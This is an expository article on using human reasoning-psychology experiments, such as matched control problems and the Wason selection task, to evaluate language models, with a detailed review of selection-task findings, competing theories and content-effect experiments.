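# Using the methods of human reasoning psychology to evaluate AI models

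## What reasoning psychology studies and why its methods are used on AI models

The psychology of reasoning studies how people draw conclusions from what they know or are told. Its experiments go back more than a century. In a typical experiment, researchers give people a short problem with a definite right answer, then change the problem slightly to see whether their answers change. Since 2022, researchers have given the same problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

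Psychologists who study reasoning care at least as much about wrong answers as about right ones, because errors provide most of the evidence for deciding between their theories. Some think the mind applies formal rules much as a logician would. Others think people imagine the possibilities the premises allow and look for a conclusion that fits them, and still others think people estimate probabilities. All of these theories predict that people will often be right, but they differ on which mistakes people will make and on which problems.

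### Valid arguments and the conditional

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Whether the conclusion is actually true is a separate question. "All fish can fly; salmon are fish; so salmon can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All dogs are animals; some animals are brown; so some dogs are brown" is invalid, although every sentence in it is true, because if bears were the only brown animals, the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false.

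Much of the research uses the conditional, a sentence of the form "if p then q", where p is the antecedent and q is the consequent. An example is the rule "If the postman is at the door, the dog barks." The rule is false only if the postman is at the door and the dog is silent. The dog can also bark at cats without breaking the rule. A person can try to draw four inferences from the rule, each by combining it with one further fact.

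| Inference | Further fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The postman is at the door (p) | The dog is barking (q) | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The dog is not barking (not q) | The postman is not at the door (not p) | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The dog is barking (q) | The postman is at the door (p) | No |
| Denying the antecedent | The postman is not at the door (not p) | The dog is not barking (not q) | No |

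The cat is a counterexample to the last two inferences, so they are invalid. In experiments, people readily draw modus ponens, but only about half draw modus tollens. The rest say that nothing follows, even though the two inferences are equally valid.

Extra information can stop people from drawing even a modus ponens inference. The psychologist Ruth Byrne reported in 1989 that people who read "If Lisa has an essay to write, she studies late in the library" and then learn that Lisa has an essay to write conclude that she studies late in the library. When the sentence "If the library stays open, she studies late in the library" is added, many of them no longer draw that conclusion. This is an error in classical logic, where an extra premise can never cancel a valid conclusion, but in ordinary conversation it is sensible to take the added sentence as a hint that the library might be shut. Psychologists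 still disagree about how to interpret the result, and some have replaced classical logic as the standard for correct reasoning with probability theory, or with logics that allow new information to overturn a conclusion. Anyone who marks a model's answer right or wrong also has to choose among these standards.

### What an experiment adds to a test score

The two versions of the Lisa problem differ in only one sentence, so a difference in the answers must come from that sentence or from chance. Experimenters test many people to reduce the role of chance. An ordinary exam has no such comparison, and its score seldom shows why someone got an answer right.

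Kozzy Voudouris, a Cambridge researcher, illustrates the difficulty with a cat that George Romanes described in 1892. The cat jumped at a door handle, held on with one paw, pressed the thumb-latch with the other and pushed at the doorpost with her hind legs until the door opened. She may have understood the latch, copied the people she had watched, as Romanes suggested, or found the movements by trial and error. Her success with one door is consistent with all three explanations, but testing her on a slightly different door would help to separate them. A cat that understood latches could probably open it, while a cat that had learned a fixed routine would probably fail, and might fail even at the original door if it were painted a new colour.

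The same method works on language models. In a test that Voudouris describes, several models read about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and correctly answered that a character who had seen only the label would expect chocolate. They gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. This error makes their first answer look less like reasoning about another person's beliefs and more like a memory of a well-known test, or a reaction to the word on the label.

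*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method. The experimenter starts from a hypothesis that a subject with ability X should do Y, and a subject without it should do Z. Behaviour Y may have some other cause, so the experimenter also needs a control condition, a version of the problem that differs only in the factor under test. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for biases in language models, builds its items in such pairs. One version of a problem might contain an irrelevant number that could pull the answer towards it, and the other leaves the number out.

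A subject may also have an ability and fail to show it. People who can add sometimes get easy sums wrong. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence, what a reasoner is able to do, from performance, what it does on one occasion under particular conditions.

### Language models as experimental subjects

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It learns to do this through training. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. To respond to a user's text, called the prompt, the software picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software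 always picks the most likely word. At higher settings, the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run, so a single answer is weak evidence and researchers have to ask many times.

A language model can answer immediately or first write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each new word depends on all the text so far, including the model's own, so the model can use the steps as a person doing long division uses a notepad. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out such steps before it answers.

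An experimenter can give the same AI model two matched versions of a puzzle, because the model can start each one in a fresh conversation. A person who has just solved one version would remember it when given the other. However, the model's training text probably includes the classic puzzles and their published solutions. The presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data is called contamination. Human experiments have the same problem on a far smaller scale when psychology students take part.

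### Construct validity

A tape measure gives a person's height directly. Nothing gives reasoning ability directly, so researchers infer it from performance on tests. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. (The word "valid" has a different meaning here from the one it has in logic.)

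The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl first set it out in 1955. To support it, scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others.

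Ordinary features of a test can limit what its scores show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score is a poor guide to how well a model handles large numbers. The paper reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, 18.5 per cent of which dealt with reasoning. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

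Reasoning problems are especially prone to this weakness because a model can reach the right answer in many ways. It may answer "valid" to a valid argument because it worked through the argument, because the problem was in its training data, because the conclusion is plausible, or because it tends to answer "valid" whatever the question.

### How the borrowing began, and its three aims

Researchers who give these problems to models want to know whether the models answer correctly, whether they make the same kinds of mistakes as people, or how they reach their answers. The early studies often had more than one of these aims.

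*Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) credits Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz with the first systematic use of cognitive psychology's methods on language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (June 2022), they gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems. One describes Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly, which is a middling result by the first aim. But all twelve answers were ones a person might have given, either right or wrong in the usual human way, which is a perfect result by the second aim.

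Binz and Schulz still declined to conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a person in a psychology experiment. Its training data probably included many of the problems, or similar ones, and small changes to the problems led to answers that no attentive person would give. In one problem, 15 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 85 per cent are green. When they asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 per cent.

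A month later Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, tried to avoid contamination by writing new problems. They kept the logical form fixed and changed only the content. One version of a problem might use the believable claim that ants are smaller than whales, another the unbelievable claim that whales are smaller than ants, and a third the meaningless claim that "kleegs" are smaller than "feps". Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, reasoned better about believable material, much as people do. The study relied on earlier experiments for its human data. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues later expanded it in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), giving the new problems to people and to more models. This made the comparison much firmer, and people and models showed similar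 content effects on the harder problems.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, pursued the third aim further. They wrote 200 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models. Among the earlier models, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. To test whether this was because the ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning, the experimenters told them not to. ChatGPT-4's accuracy on the mathematical questions fell only from 95 to 88 per cent, so the written steps helped a little but could not be the whole explanation.

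Each aim needs different evidence. The first needs only an answer key, and the second needs human answers to the same problems, including the mistakes. The third needs more than a close match with human answers, because models may produce those answers through fundamentally different mechanisms, as *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) points out. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, concludes that stronger claims need stronger evidence. A claim that a model's answers parallel those of a human population requires a comparison with data from that population. A claim that the model works as a human mind does also requires intervening inside it, for instance by disabling a component and observing whether the model's behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

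### What the tasks are for in late 2026

When this work began, people could seriously doubt that language models reason at all. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics, has since answered that question. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he made it with Claude, the model of his employer, Anthropic. Breitner, who wrote one of the programs that checked the proof, calls it "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

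There are other cases. In early October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model, which took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reported a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how much computing time certain logic problems require.

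A model that proves theorems can reason, but it may not reason equally well about every subject and in every wording. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians got the abstract version of the selection task, a four-card puzzle about a conditional rule, right less than half the time. This suggests that mathematicians don't always apply their reasoning ability outside their usual work. Psychologists' tasks are useful for finding the same kind of gap in models because they can show when and why an answer depends on a problem's wording, its content or a memory of something similar. A proof checker can't find these gaps because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not how the model found it.

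The classic problems are unsuitable for evaluating AI models in their original form. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and colleagues observed that human-like biases had largely disappeared from newer models, and suggested that the problems had either become too easy or leaked into the training data. A perfect score could have either cause. The remaining errors are worth finding, partly because, as Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out in 2022, people checking a model's work may well overlook mistakes that follow human biases they share.

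## How the Wason selection task works and what it showed in people

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966 to find out whether people with no training in logic look for evidence that could prove a claim false. Most of his participants did not. Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, judge that no other experiment has led to more psychological research on rationality. Psychologists now know fairly well what people do in the task, but they disagree about why, and some deny that people are making a mistake.

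### One problem, card by card

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The experimenter gives a rule about these four cards: "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other side." Participants have to pick the cards, and only those cards, that they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

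They need to turn over the D card, because the rule is false if the number on its back is not a 3. They don't need the K card, because the rule makes no claim about cards without a D. They don't need the 3 card either, though it is tempting, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. They do need the 7 card, because a D on its back would make the rule false.

The correct answer is therefore D and 7. For any rule of the form "if p then q", it is the p card and the not-q card. Hardly anyone gave the correct answer in Wason's early studies. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite figures of 46 per cent for p and q; 33 per cent for p alone; 7 per cent for p, q and not-q; and 4 per cent for p and not-q.

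Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, point out that when people are shown both sides of a card with a vowel and an odd number, nearly everyone agrees that it breaks the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. One participant they interviewed during the task declined to pick a card showing 5, then correctly explained that an E on its back would make the rule false.

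### What people choose

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, collected the results of 228 experiments with rules of the form "if p then q" and sorted the rules into three kinds. Abstract rules link arbitrary things such as letters and numbers. Everyday rules describe something familiar, such as which means of transport a person takes to which destination. Deontic rules state what people must or may do, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 19", and participants look for possible rule-breakers. The table gives the four most common selections.

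| Kind of rule | Experiments | p only | p and q | p, q and not-q | p and not-q (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

Each row adds up to about 100 per cent, so the table leaves out everyone who made some other selection. This makes the correct answer look more common than it is. In one large experiment with an abstract rule, 20 of 351 participants (about 6 per cent) chose the correct pair. *The Abstract Selection Task* (Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, 2007) also puts the usual figure for abstract rules below 10 per cent.

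Results also vary more between experiments than the averages suggest. Ragni and colleagues ranked the four selections by frequency within each experiment and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.34 for abstract rules, 0.25 for everyday rules and 0.54 for deontic ones. This much agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is modest for abstract and everyday rules. The firm findings are that few people choose the correct pair when the rule is abstract and that most do when it is deontic. Researchers disagree about why realistic rules help.

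### Whether people choose each card separately

Some theories of the task treat it as four small decisions. A person looks at each card, decides whether to turn it and moves on to the next. If that is right, a researcher who knows how many people choose each card can work out how often every combination should occur, simply by multiplying probabilities. Ragni and colleagues tested this with entropy, a measure from information theory of how hard something is to predict. For the selections in an experiment it is

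H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the proportion of participants who made selection i. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose half of a group choose both p and q, and the other half choose neither. Half the group therefore choose p, and half choose q. If people decided on each card independently, about a quarter of the group would choose both cards, a quarter only p, a quarter only q and a quarter neither. Four equally common selections have an entropy of 2 bits. The two selections in this example have an entropy of only 1 bit, so the choices are more predictable than independent decisions would be.

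In the experiment with 351 participants, 69 per cent chose p, 49 per cent q, 26 per cent not-q and 19 per cent not-p. The entropy of their selections across the 16 possible combinations of cards, including all four and none, was 2.8 bits. Ragni and colleagues then simulated the experiment 10,000 times, each time with 351 participants who chose each card independently with those probabilities. The average entropy of the simulations was 3.13 bits, and none had an entropy as low as 2.8.

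They repeated the comparison on all 228 experiments, using only the four common selections because many published reports give only those. The real experiments had lower average entropy than their simulations for all three kinds of rule: 1.32 bits against 1.42 for abstract rules, 1.51 against 1.66 for everyday rules and 1.06 against 1.21 for deontic rules. A later version of the analysis, whose abstract Khemlani (2018) reproduces in *50 years of the selection task*, reports the same result for 99 experiments.

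The test rules out the possibility that everyone chooses cards using the same four independent probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about how any one person chooses. For example, half the participants might pick each card with a probability of 80 per cent and the other half with a probability of 20 per cent, all deciding card by card. In the pooled results, a person who chose one card would still be more likely to have chosen another, because that person probably belongs to the first group, and the entropy would fall below that of the simulations.

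### Confirmation and matching

The popular choice of D and 3 has two obvious explanations. People may be trying to confirm the rule by looking for a card with D on one side and 3 on the other. Or they may pick D and 3 because the rule mentions them, without thinking much about what the cards could prove, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. Both explanations predict the same choice with the ordinary rule, so experiments using only that rule can't tell them apart.

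In 1973 Jonathan Evans and J. S. Lynch did this by putting "not" into the first half of the rule, the second half or both. Adding "not" changes which cards would confirm the rule and could falsify it, but the rule still names the same letter and number. The next table shows which cards each tendency favours. The last two columns show how many people chose each number card, averaged over the studies that Oaksford and Chater pooled.

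| Rule | Matching | Confirming | Falsifying (correct) | Chose 3 | Chose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If D, then 3 | D, 3 | D, 3 | D, 7 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| If D, then not 3 | D, 3 | D, 7 | D, 3 | 14.8 | 4.7 |
| If not D, then 3 | D, 3 | K, 3 | K, 7 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| If not D, then not 3 | D, 3 | K, 7 | K, 3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

In the second row, a person who wants to confirm "if D, then not 3" would turn the 7, but about three times as many people turned the 3. The 3 is also the correct card, so most participants seem to reason well once the rule contains a "not". Matching is a simpler explanation, because participants are still choosing the cards named in the rule, and with this rule those cards happen to be correct. Anyone who used only this version of the task would badly overestimate participants' logical ability.

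Matching does not explain which letter cards people chose. In all four versions, they preferred the card that makes the first half of the rule true, which is K when the rule says "if not D", so they do notice the first "not". Matching bias mainly affects the second half of the rule, and even there the preference for the 3 is slight in the last row.

Matching also depends on how people understand the negation. "Not a D" is an odd way to refer to a K, and on a table with both letters and numbers it could also refer to a 3 or a 7. Oaksford and Chater report that an earlier experiment by Oaksford and Stenning removed this ambiguity and that matching then disappeared. Other experimenters had made it disappear by using realistic rules. Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that the matching theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can always suppose that another process took over when people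 choose differently.

### Whether p and q is really the wrong answer

Wason took his standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a general law but never confirm it. On that view, a scientist should look only for possible refutations, and a participant should turn only the p and not-q cards. Many philosophers of science have since given up this view and hold that evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. Oaksford and Chater asked which cards are best to turn by this probabilistic standard.

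They illustrate it with the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. A researcher could question someone who has eaten tripe (p), someone who has not (not-p), someone who feels sick (q) or someone who feels well (not-q). The tripe eater is clearly worth asking. A person who feels well might have eaten tripe, which would refute the hypothesis, but most people who feel well have not eaten any, so the question would usually be a waste of time. Asking a sick person seems more useful, although no answer could refute the hypothesis.

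To make this precise, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses. Under dependence, p always brings q. Under independence, p makes no difference to q. The participant starts out uncertain between them, and each card is worth the amount by which turning it should reduce that uncertainty on average:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after turning the card

Uncertainty is again entropy, here over the two hypotheses. It is 1 bit when they are equally probable and 0 when one is certain.

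As an example, take a large pack in which 10 per cent of cards have a p and 20 per cent have a q, whichever hypothesis is true. The two hypotheses then disagree only about how the ps and qs go together. Out of 100 cards one would expect these numbers:

| | p with q | p with not-q | not-p with q | not-p with not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Independence | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |

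Suppose the participant gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit, and turns a p card. The back is certain to show a q under dependence and has a 2 in 10 chance of showing one under independence, so the overall chance of a q is 60 per cent. If a q appears, Bayes' rule raises the probability of dependence from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.65 bits. If a not-q appears, dependence is false and no uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty after turning the card is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.39, or 0.61 bits.

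Turning a q card reveals a p in 10 cases out of 20 under dependence and in 2 out of 20 under independence, so the overall chance of a p is 30 per cent. A p again raises the probability of dependence to 0.83 and leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. A not-p lowers it to 0.36 and leaves 0.94 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94, or about 0.85 bits, so the gain is 0.15 bits. The not-q card, which Wason's participants neglected, could refute dependence outright, but the chance of finding a p on its back is only 5 per cent, and the far more likely not-p hardly changes the probability of dependence. The gain is 0.05 bits for the not-q card and 0.01 bits for the not-p card.

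The order is therefore p, q, not-q, not-p, and people's choices follow it. In 34 abstract tasks with 845 participants, Oaksford and Chater found that 89 per cent chose p, 62 per cent q, 25 per cent not-q and 16 per cent not-p. Judged by expected information, the usual "error" of choosing p and q is the best choice of two cards, but only narrowly. Turning both p and q should yield about 0.66 bits, while turning p and not-q should yield about 0.64, because the p card provides most of the information in either pair.

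(The example follows a revision that Oaksford and Chater made in 2003, which Vindrola and Crupi describe. In the original version, q is equally probable among not-p cards under both hypotheses, so the not-p card never tells the participant anything.)

The same calculation also explains much of what looks like matching. "Not a 3" covers every other number, so it is common. When the second half of a rule is common instead of rare, the card that could falsify the rule becomes more informative than the card that could confirm it. Oaksford and Chater's model therefore rates the 3 as more informative than the 7 for all four rules in the negation design. The design can distinguish matching from a wish to confirm, but not from a sensible search for information.

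### The rarity assumption

The example depends on p and q being rare. Oaksford and Chater defend assuming rarity as a reasonable habit, because the properties people make causal claims about are usually rare in daily life. Vindrola and Crupi accept the mathematics but reject the assumption. In many versions of the task, the rule concerns vowels and even numbers, and nothing in the instructions suggests that even numbers are rarer than odd ones. A participant with no reason to expect one more than the other should give each a probability of one half.

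That one change reverses the result. If P(q) is 0.5 in the example above, the gain from the q card drops from 0.15 to about 0.01 bits, while the gain from the not-q card stays at 0.05. Vindrola and Crupi held P(q) at 0.5 and found that, across a fine grid of values for the other parameters, the not-q card always had a higher gain than the q card, and p with not-q always had a higher gain than p with q. They argue that if people carry the rarity assumption over from everyday life, their error resembles a visual illusion, in which a habit that usually works produces a wrong answer.

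Their objection is convincing for the rule about vowels and even numbers but weaker for the rule about D and 3, because a particular letter is rarer than all the others together, and so is a particular number. But a defence of human reasoning that held for one of Wason's rules and failed for another would be strange, because people answer both in much the same way.

The instructions restrict the rule to the four cards on the table, so turning D and 7 shows with certainty whether it is true, without using probabilities. This is also a difficulty for Oaksford and Chater's account, which assumes that participants treat the four cards as a sample from a large pack or as instances of a general law. Several researchers think that whether real participants interpret the task this way matters more than the choice between Popper's falsificationism and a probabilistic account.

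### What people take the task to be

Stenning and van Lambalgen interviewed 29 people about their choices and found that the instructions can be read in more than one way. Someone may take "one side" to mean the visible face and "the other side" to mean the back. On that reading only the D card needs turning, because no other card has a D on its face. Someone else may assume that the rule also works in reverse, so that a 3 has to go with a D. A person who combines the two readings has good reason to turn D and 3. Turning D alone and turning D and 3 are two of the most common wrong answers, but each is correct for someone who reads the instructions in the corresponding way.

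Gebauer and Laming gave each participant the same problem six times. People mostly repeated their first choice, and Gebauer and Laming concluded that nearly everyone was reasoning correctly from a fixed but unintended reading of the rule. Stenning and van Lambalgen doubt this because people might have wanted to appear consistent, especially since nobody told them whether they were right.

Their own classroom test also counts against it. They gave 81 students one of four wordings of the rule. Under one wording, a card with a vowel on its back had to have an even number on its face, so the only card worth turning was the one showing an odd number, and turning a letter card was pointless. Only three of the 18 students given this wording avoided the letter cards. The four groups answered in much the same way, and their answers resembled Wason's original results. If the students had definite readings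 of the rule, such a large change in its meaning should have affected their answers. It seems more likely that many of them read it superficially.

Interviewing people made them think harder, and they gave very different reasons for choosing the same cards. Stenning and van Lambalgen conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single explanation of the p and q choice. In one of their experiments, participants were told that one of two rules, "if U, then 8" and "if I, then 8", was true and the other false, and had to find out which. Those who chose only the 8 reasoned that the letter on its back would show which rule was true. They were wrong, since a U with an 8 is compatible with either rule being the true one, but they were reasoning rather than just picking a card named in the rules. Stenning and van Lambalgen acknowledge that talking to a tutor changes how a person thinks, so interviews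 may not reveal how the same person would have reasoned alone. *A little logic goes a long way* (2004) argues more broadly that cognitive theories have underplayed interpretation.

*Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) also starts from comprehension but describes a definite procedure. On hearing the rule, people derive consequences that they could test directly, starting with the easiest, and stop once the rule seems relevant enough to have been worth stating. They then select the cards that test those consequences. From "if D, then 3", a person may infer that the D card should have a 3 on its back, and select D. Or they may infer that there are cards with both a D and a 3, and select the D and 3 cards. Inferring that no card should have a D without a 3 takes more effort, and most people stop before they get to it.

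This explanation predicts that people should easily find the right cards for a rule such as "if D, then not 3", because the rule directly denies that D and 3 go together. They do so in the negation design. An ordinary rule should also become easier when the story around it makes the exception worth looking for. Sperber and colleagues tested this with a story about an engineer who has to check whether a machine is printing cards correctly, and people did well in some conditions. Stenning and van Lambalgen note that an apparently similar experiment by Griggs in 1984 found no such improvement, and that the engineer story may have given participants a strong hint about which exception to look for.

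Oaksford and Chater (1995) replied in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* that their theory accounts for what makes a card relevant. If so, the two theories describe the same choices at different levels and need not compete. But they support different conclusions about the participants. Oaksford and Chater's theory implies that participants are good at gathering evidence, while the theory of Sperber and colleagues implies that they have hardly started to reason about evidence when they choose, so the task reveals little about how well they could do it.

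### The attempt to reduce the number of theories

By 2017, Ragni and colleagues had counted 15 theories of the selection task, a number they called embarrassing for cognitive science. They intended their meta-analysis to eliminate as many as possible. In their view, the entropy test ruled out every theory in which people choose each card independently of the others. They then set aside theories that make no numerical predictions about how often people choose each combination of cards, leaving two theories.

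One of the oldest theories of the task is a flow chart with three levels of insight, which Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970. People with no insight choose only cards that the rule names, either p alone or both p and q if they also read the rule in reverse. People with partial insight consider all four cards and add any that could verify the rule or, if none are left, any that could falsify it, which can lead them to choose p, q and not-q. People with complete insight choose only the cards that could falsify the rule.

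The second is the model of Klauer and colleagues, in which a participant either guesses or reasons. Participants who guess decide about each card separately, while those who reason draw one or two inferences from the rule, such as modus ponens or modus tollens, and choose the cards to which the inferences apply. The model has ten adjustable parameters and is meant to predict the frequency of all 16 selections. Ragni and colleagues reduced it to four parameters to compare it with the insight model, which has three. The insight model fitted the four common selections better, and they declared it the only surviving model.

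David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer disputed this in 2020. In their abstract, which *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reprints, one of their two main complaints is that some of the predictions Ragni and colleagues used to eliminate theories do not distinguish well between theories. The other is that the insight model often fails to fit the data and is "non-identifiable", meaning that different values of its parameters lead to the same predictions.

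The model's steps help explain the second complaint. In the model, a person can choose p and q by reading the rule in both directions with no insight, or by reading it in one direction and then adding q through partial insight. The number of people who choose p and q can't show how many took each route. The model also has three parameters to fit to only three independent numbers from each experiment, because the shares of the four selections must add up to 100 per cent.

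Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied to Kellen and Klauer in the same journal issue. They see no point in modelling rare selections, such as turning no cards, which they regard as guesses. They also say that Kellen and Klauer criticise the use of correlations to show that choices depend on each other, whereas the meta-analysis used entropy. This only partly answers the criticism, because pooling different kinds of people can lower entropy just as it can create correlations. Ragni and Johnson-Laird also cite older evidence against the guessing model. When people face the task repeatedly, they first look for some examples that fit the rule and then search exhaustively for counterexamples, which suggests that the standard task tests them at an early stage. In a rejoinder, whose abstract appears in ScienceGate's *wason selection task*, Kellen and Klauer attributed much of the reply to conceptual and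 methodological confusions.

Even if the insight model is the best of those that make numerical predictions, the others may still be correct, because a theory can be true but too vague to predict a percentage. The supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, the 2018 version of the meta-analysis, criticises the rival theories one by one, often because nobody has turned them into a computer program. It makes this criticism of relevance theory and of Stenning and van Lambalgen's account of multiple interpretations. Kellen and Klauer think that psychologists are "still far from a much-needed theoretical winnowing". A participant who turns D and 3 may be matching, trying to confirm the rule, reading it in reverse, looking for the most informative cards or stopping at the first consequence that comes to mind. The score is the same in every case, so it does not identify the process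 behind the answer, whether a person or a language model takes the test.

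## Controls for content and familiarity

Changing the subject of a selection task while keeping its logical form can rule out some explanations of a right or wrong answer. If performance changes, psychologists call it a content effect. They found a large one in 1971 and spent the next two decades arguing about its cause, mostly by designing new controls. Researchers who test language models now face the same argument, with the added difficulty that the test may have been in a model's training data.

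### Realistic rules, helpful and unhelpful

Wason and Shapiro's 1971 experiment used the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards for Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Ten of 16 students chose the correct pair of cards, compared with two of 16 given an abstract rule. In 1972 Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Legrenzi asked British participants about a rule on the postage needed for sealed letters, which then cost more to send than unsealed ones. Participants again did much better than with letters and numbers. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, researchers believed that a familiar setting helped people see the logical structure of the problem.

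Later attempts to reproduce the content effect often failed. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, counted 19 experiments with realistic rules about food, transport, school or the post in which nobody had to earn a benefit. Three found a substantial content effect, two found a weak one and 14 found none. Rules about food, such as what people drink with haddock, never improved performance. When Griggs and Cox tried the travel and postage problems on American students in 1982, they replicated neither result.

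Griggs and Cox then tried a rule their students knew well. Participants imagined being a police officer in a bar and saw four cards, each showing a customer's drink or age. They had to check whether anyone was breaking the rule that beer drinkers must be over the legal age. The science magazine Nautilus reports a success rate of 75 per cent.

Griggs and Cox attributed all of this to memory. Someone who has seen teenagers drinking beer can recall a violation of the rule instead of working out what one would look like. Nobody remembers anyone breaking a rule about gin and haddock, so that rule is as hard as an abstract one. The explanation could also accommodate inconsistent results. When students in Plymouth did worse on the travel rule than students in London had, Griggs and Cox suggested that the Plymouth students lived farther from Leeds and Manchester and had probably made fewer trips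 there.

The drinking-age experiment could not show that memory was responsible for the better performance, because it differed from experiments with abstract rules in several ways at once. The rule was familiar, it concerned what people may do, and participants had to look for people breaking it. To separate these factors, experimenters needed rules that were unfamiliar to participants.

### Unfamiliar rules with a purpose

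In 1985, Cheng and Holyoak tested whether giving people a reason for a rule improved their performance on the selection task. Under one rule, an immigration form with "ENTERING" on one side had to include cholera in a list of diseases on the other. Another rule required a 20-cent stamp on sealed letters. Each participant saw one rule on its own and one with a reason for it. For the form, the reason was that the list showed the passenger's inoculations and that the rule protected people against the disease. When given a reason, 85 to 90 per cent chose the correct cards, compared with a little over half without one.

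Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people have a permission schema, a small set of rules learned from everyday experience with regulations. One rule is that anyone who takes the action must satisfy the precondition, and another is that anyone who has not satisfied the precondition must not take the action. These two rules directly identify the beer drinker and the under-age customer as the cases to check, so a person can choose the right cards without making a modus tollens inference. The schema also has rules under which the other two cases are harmless. According to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues later found that teaching people about obligations improved their performance on the selection task, while teaching them formal logic did not.

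If people have such a schema, a permission rule should help them choose the correct cards even with its subject matter removed. Cheng and Holyoak tested the rule that anyone taking "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", and 61 per cent of participants chose the correct cards. Only 19 per cent did so for a rule about cards with an A on one side and a 4 on the other.

Cosmides thought that memory could still explain both results. A reason for a rule gives people a memory cue, and participants in the first experiment could go back and change their answers, so success on one problem might have helped with the other. Experience could also help with the abstract permission rule, because everyone has had to meet some precondition before being allowed to do something, while hardly anyone has experience of rules about the backs of cards. Participants also read the permission rule twice, in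 different words, and the card rule only once. As a fairer comparison, she proposed a problem in which a scientist checks the rule "If one takes action A, then situation B will occur". This rule is just as abstract, and everyone has experience of actions that have consequences.

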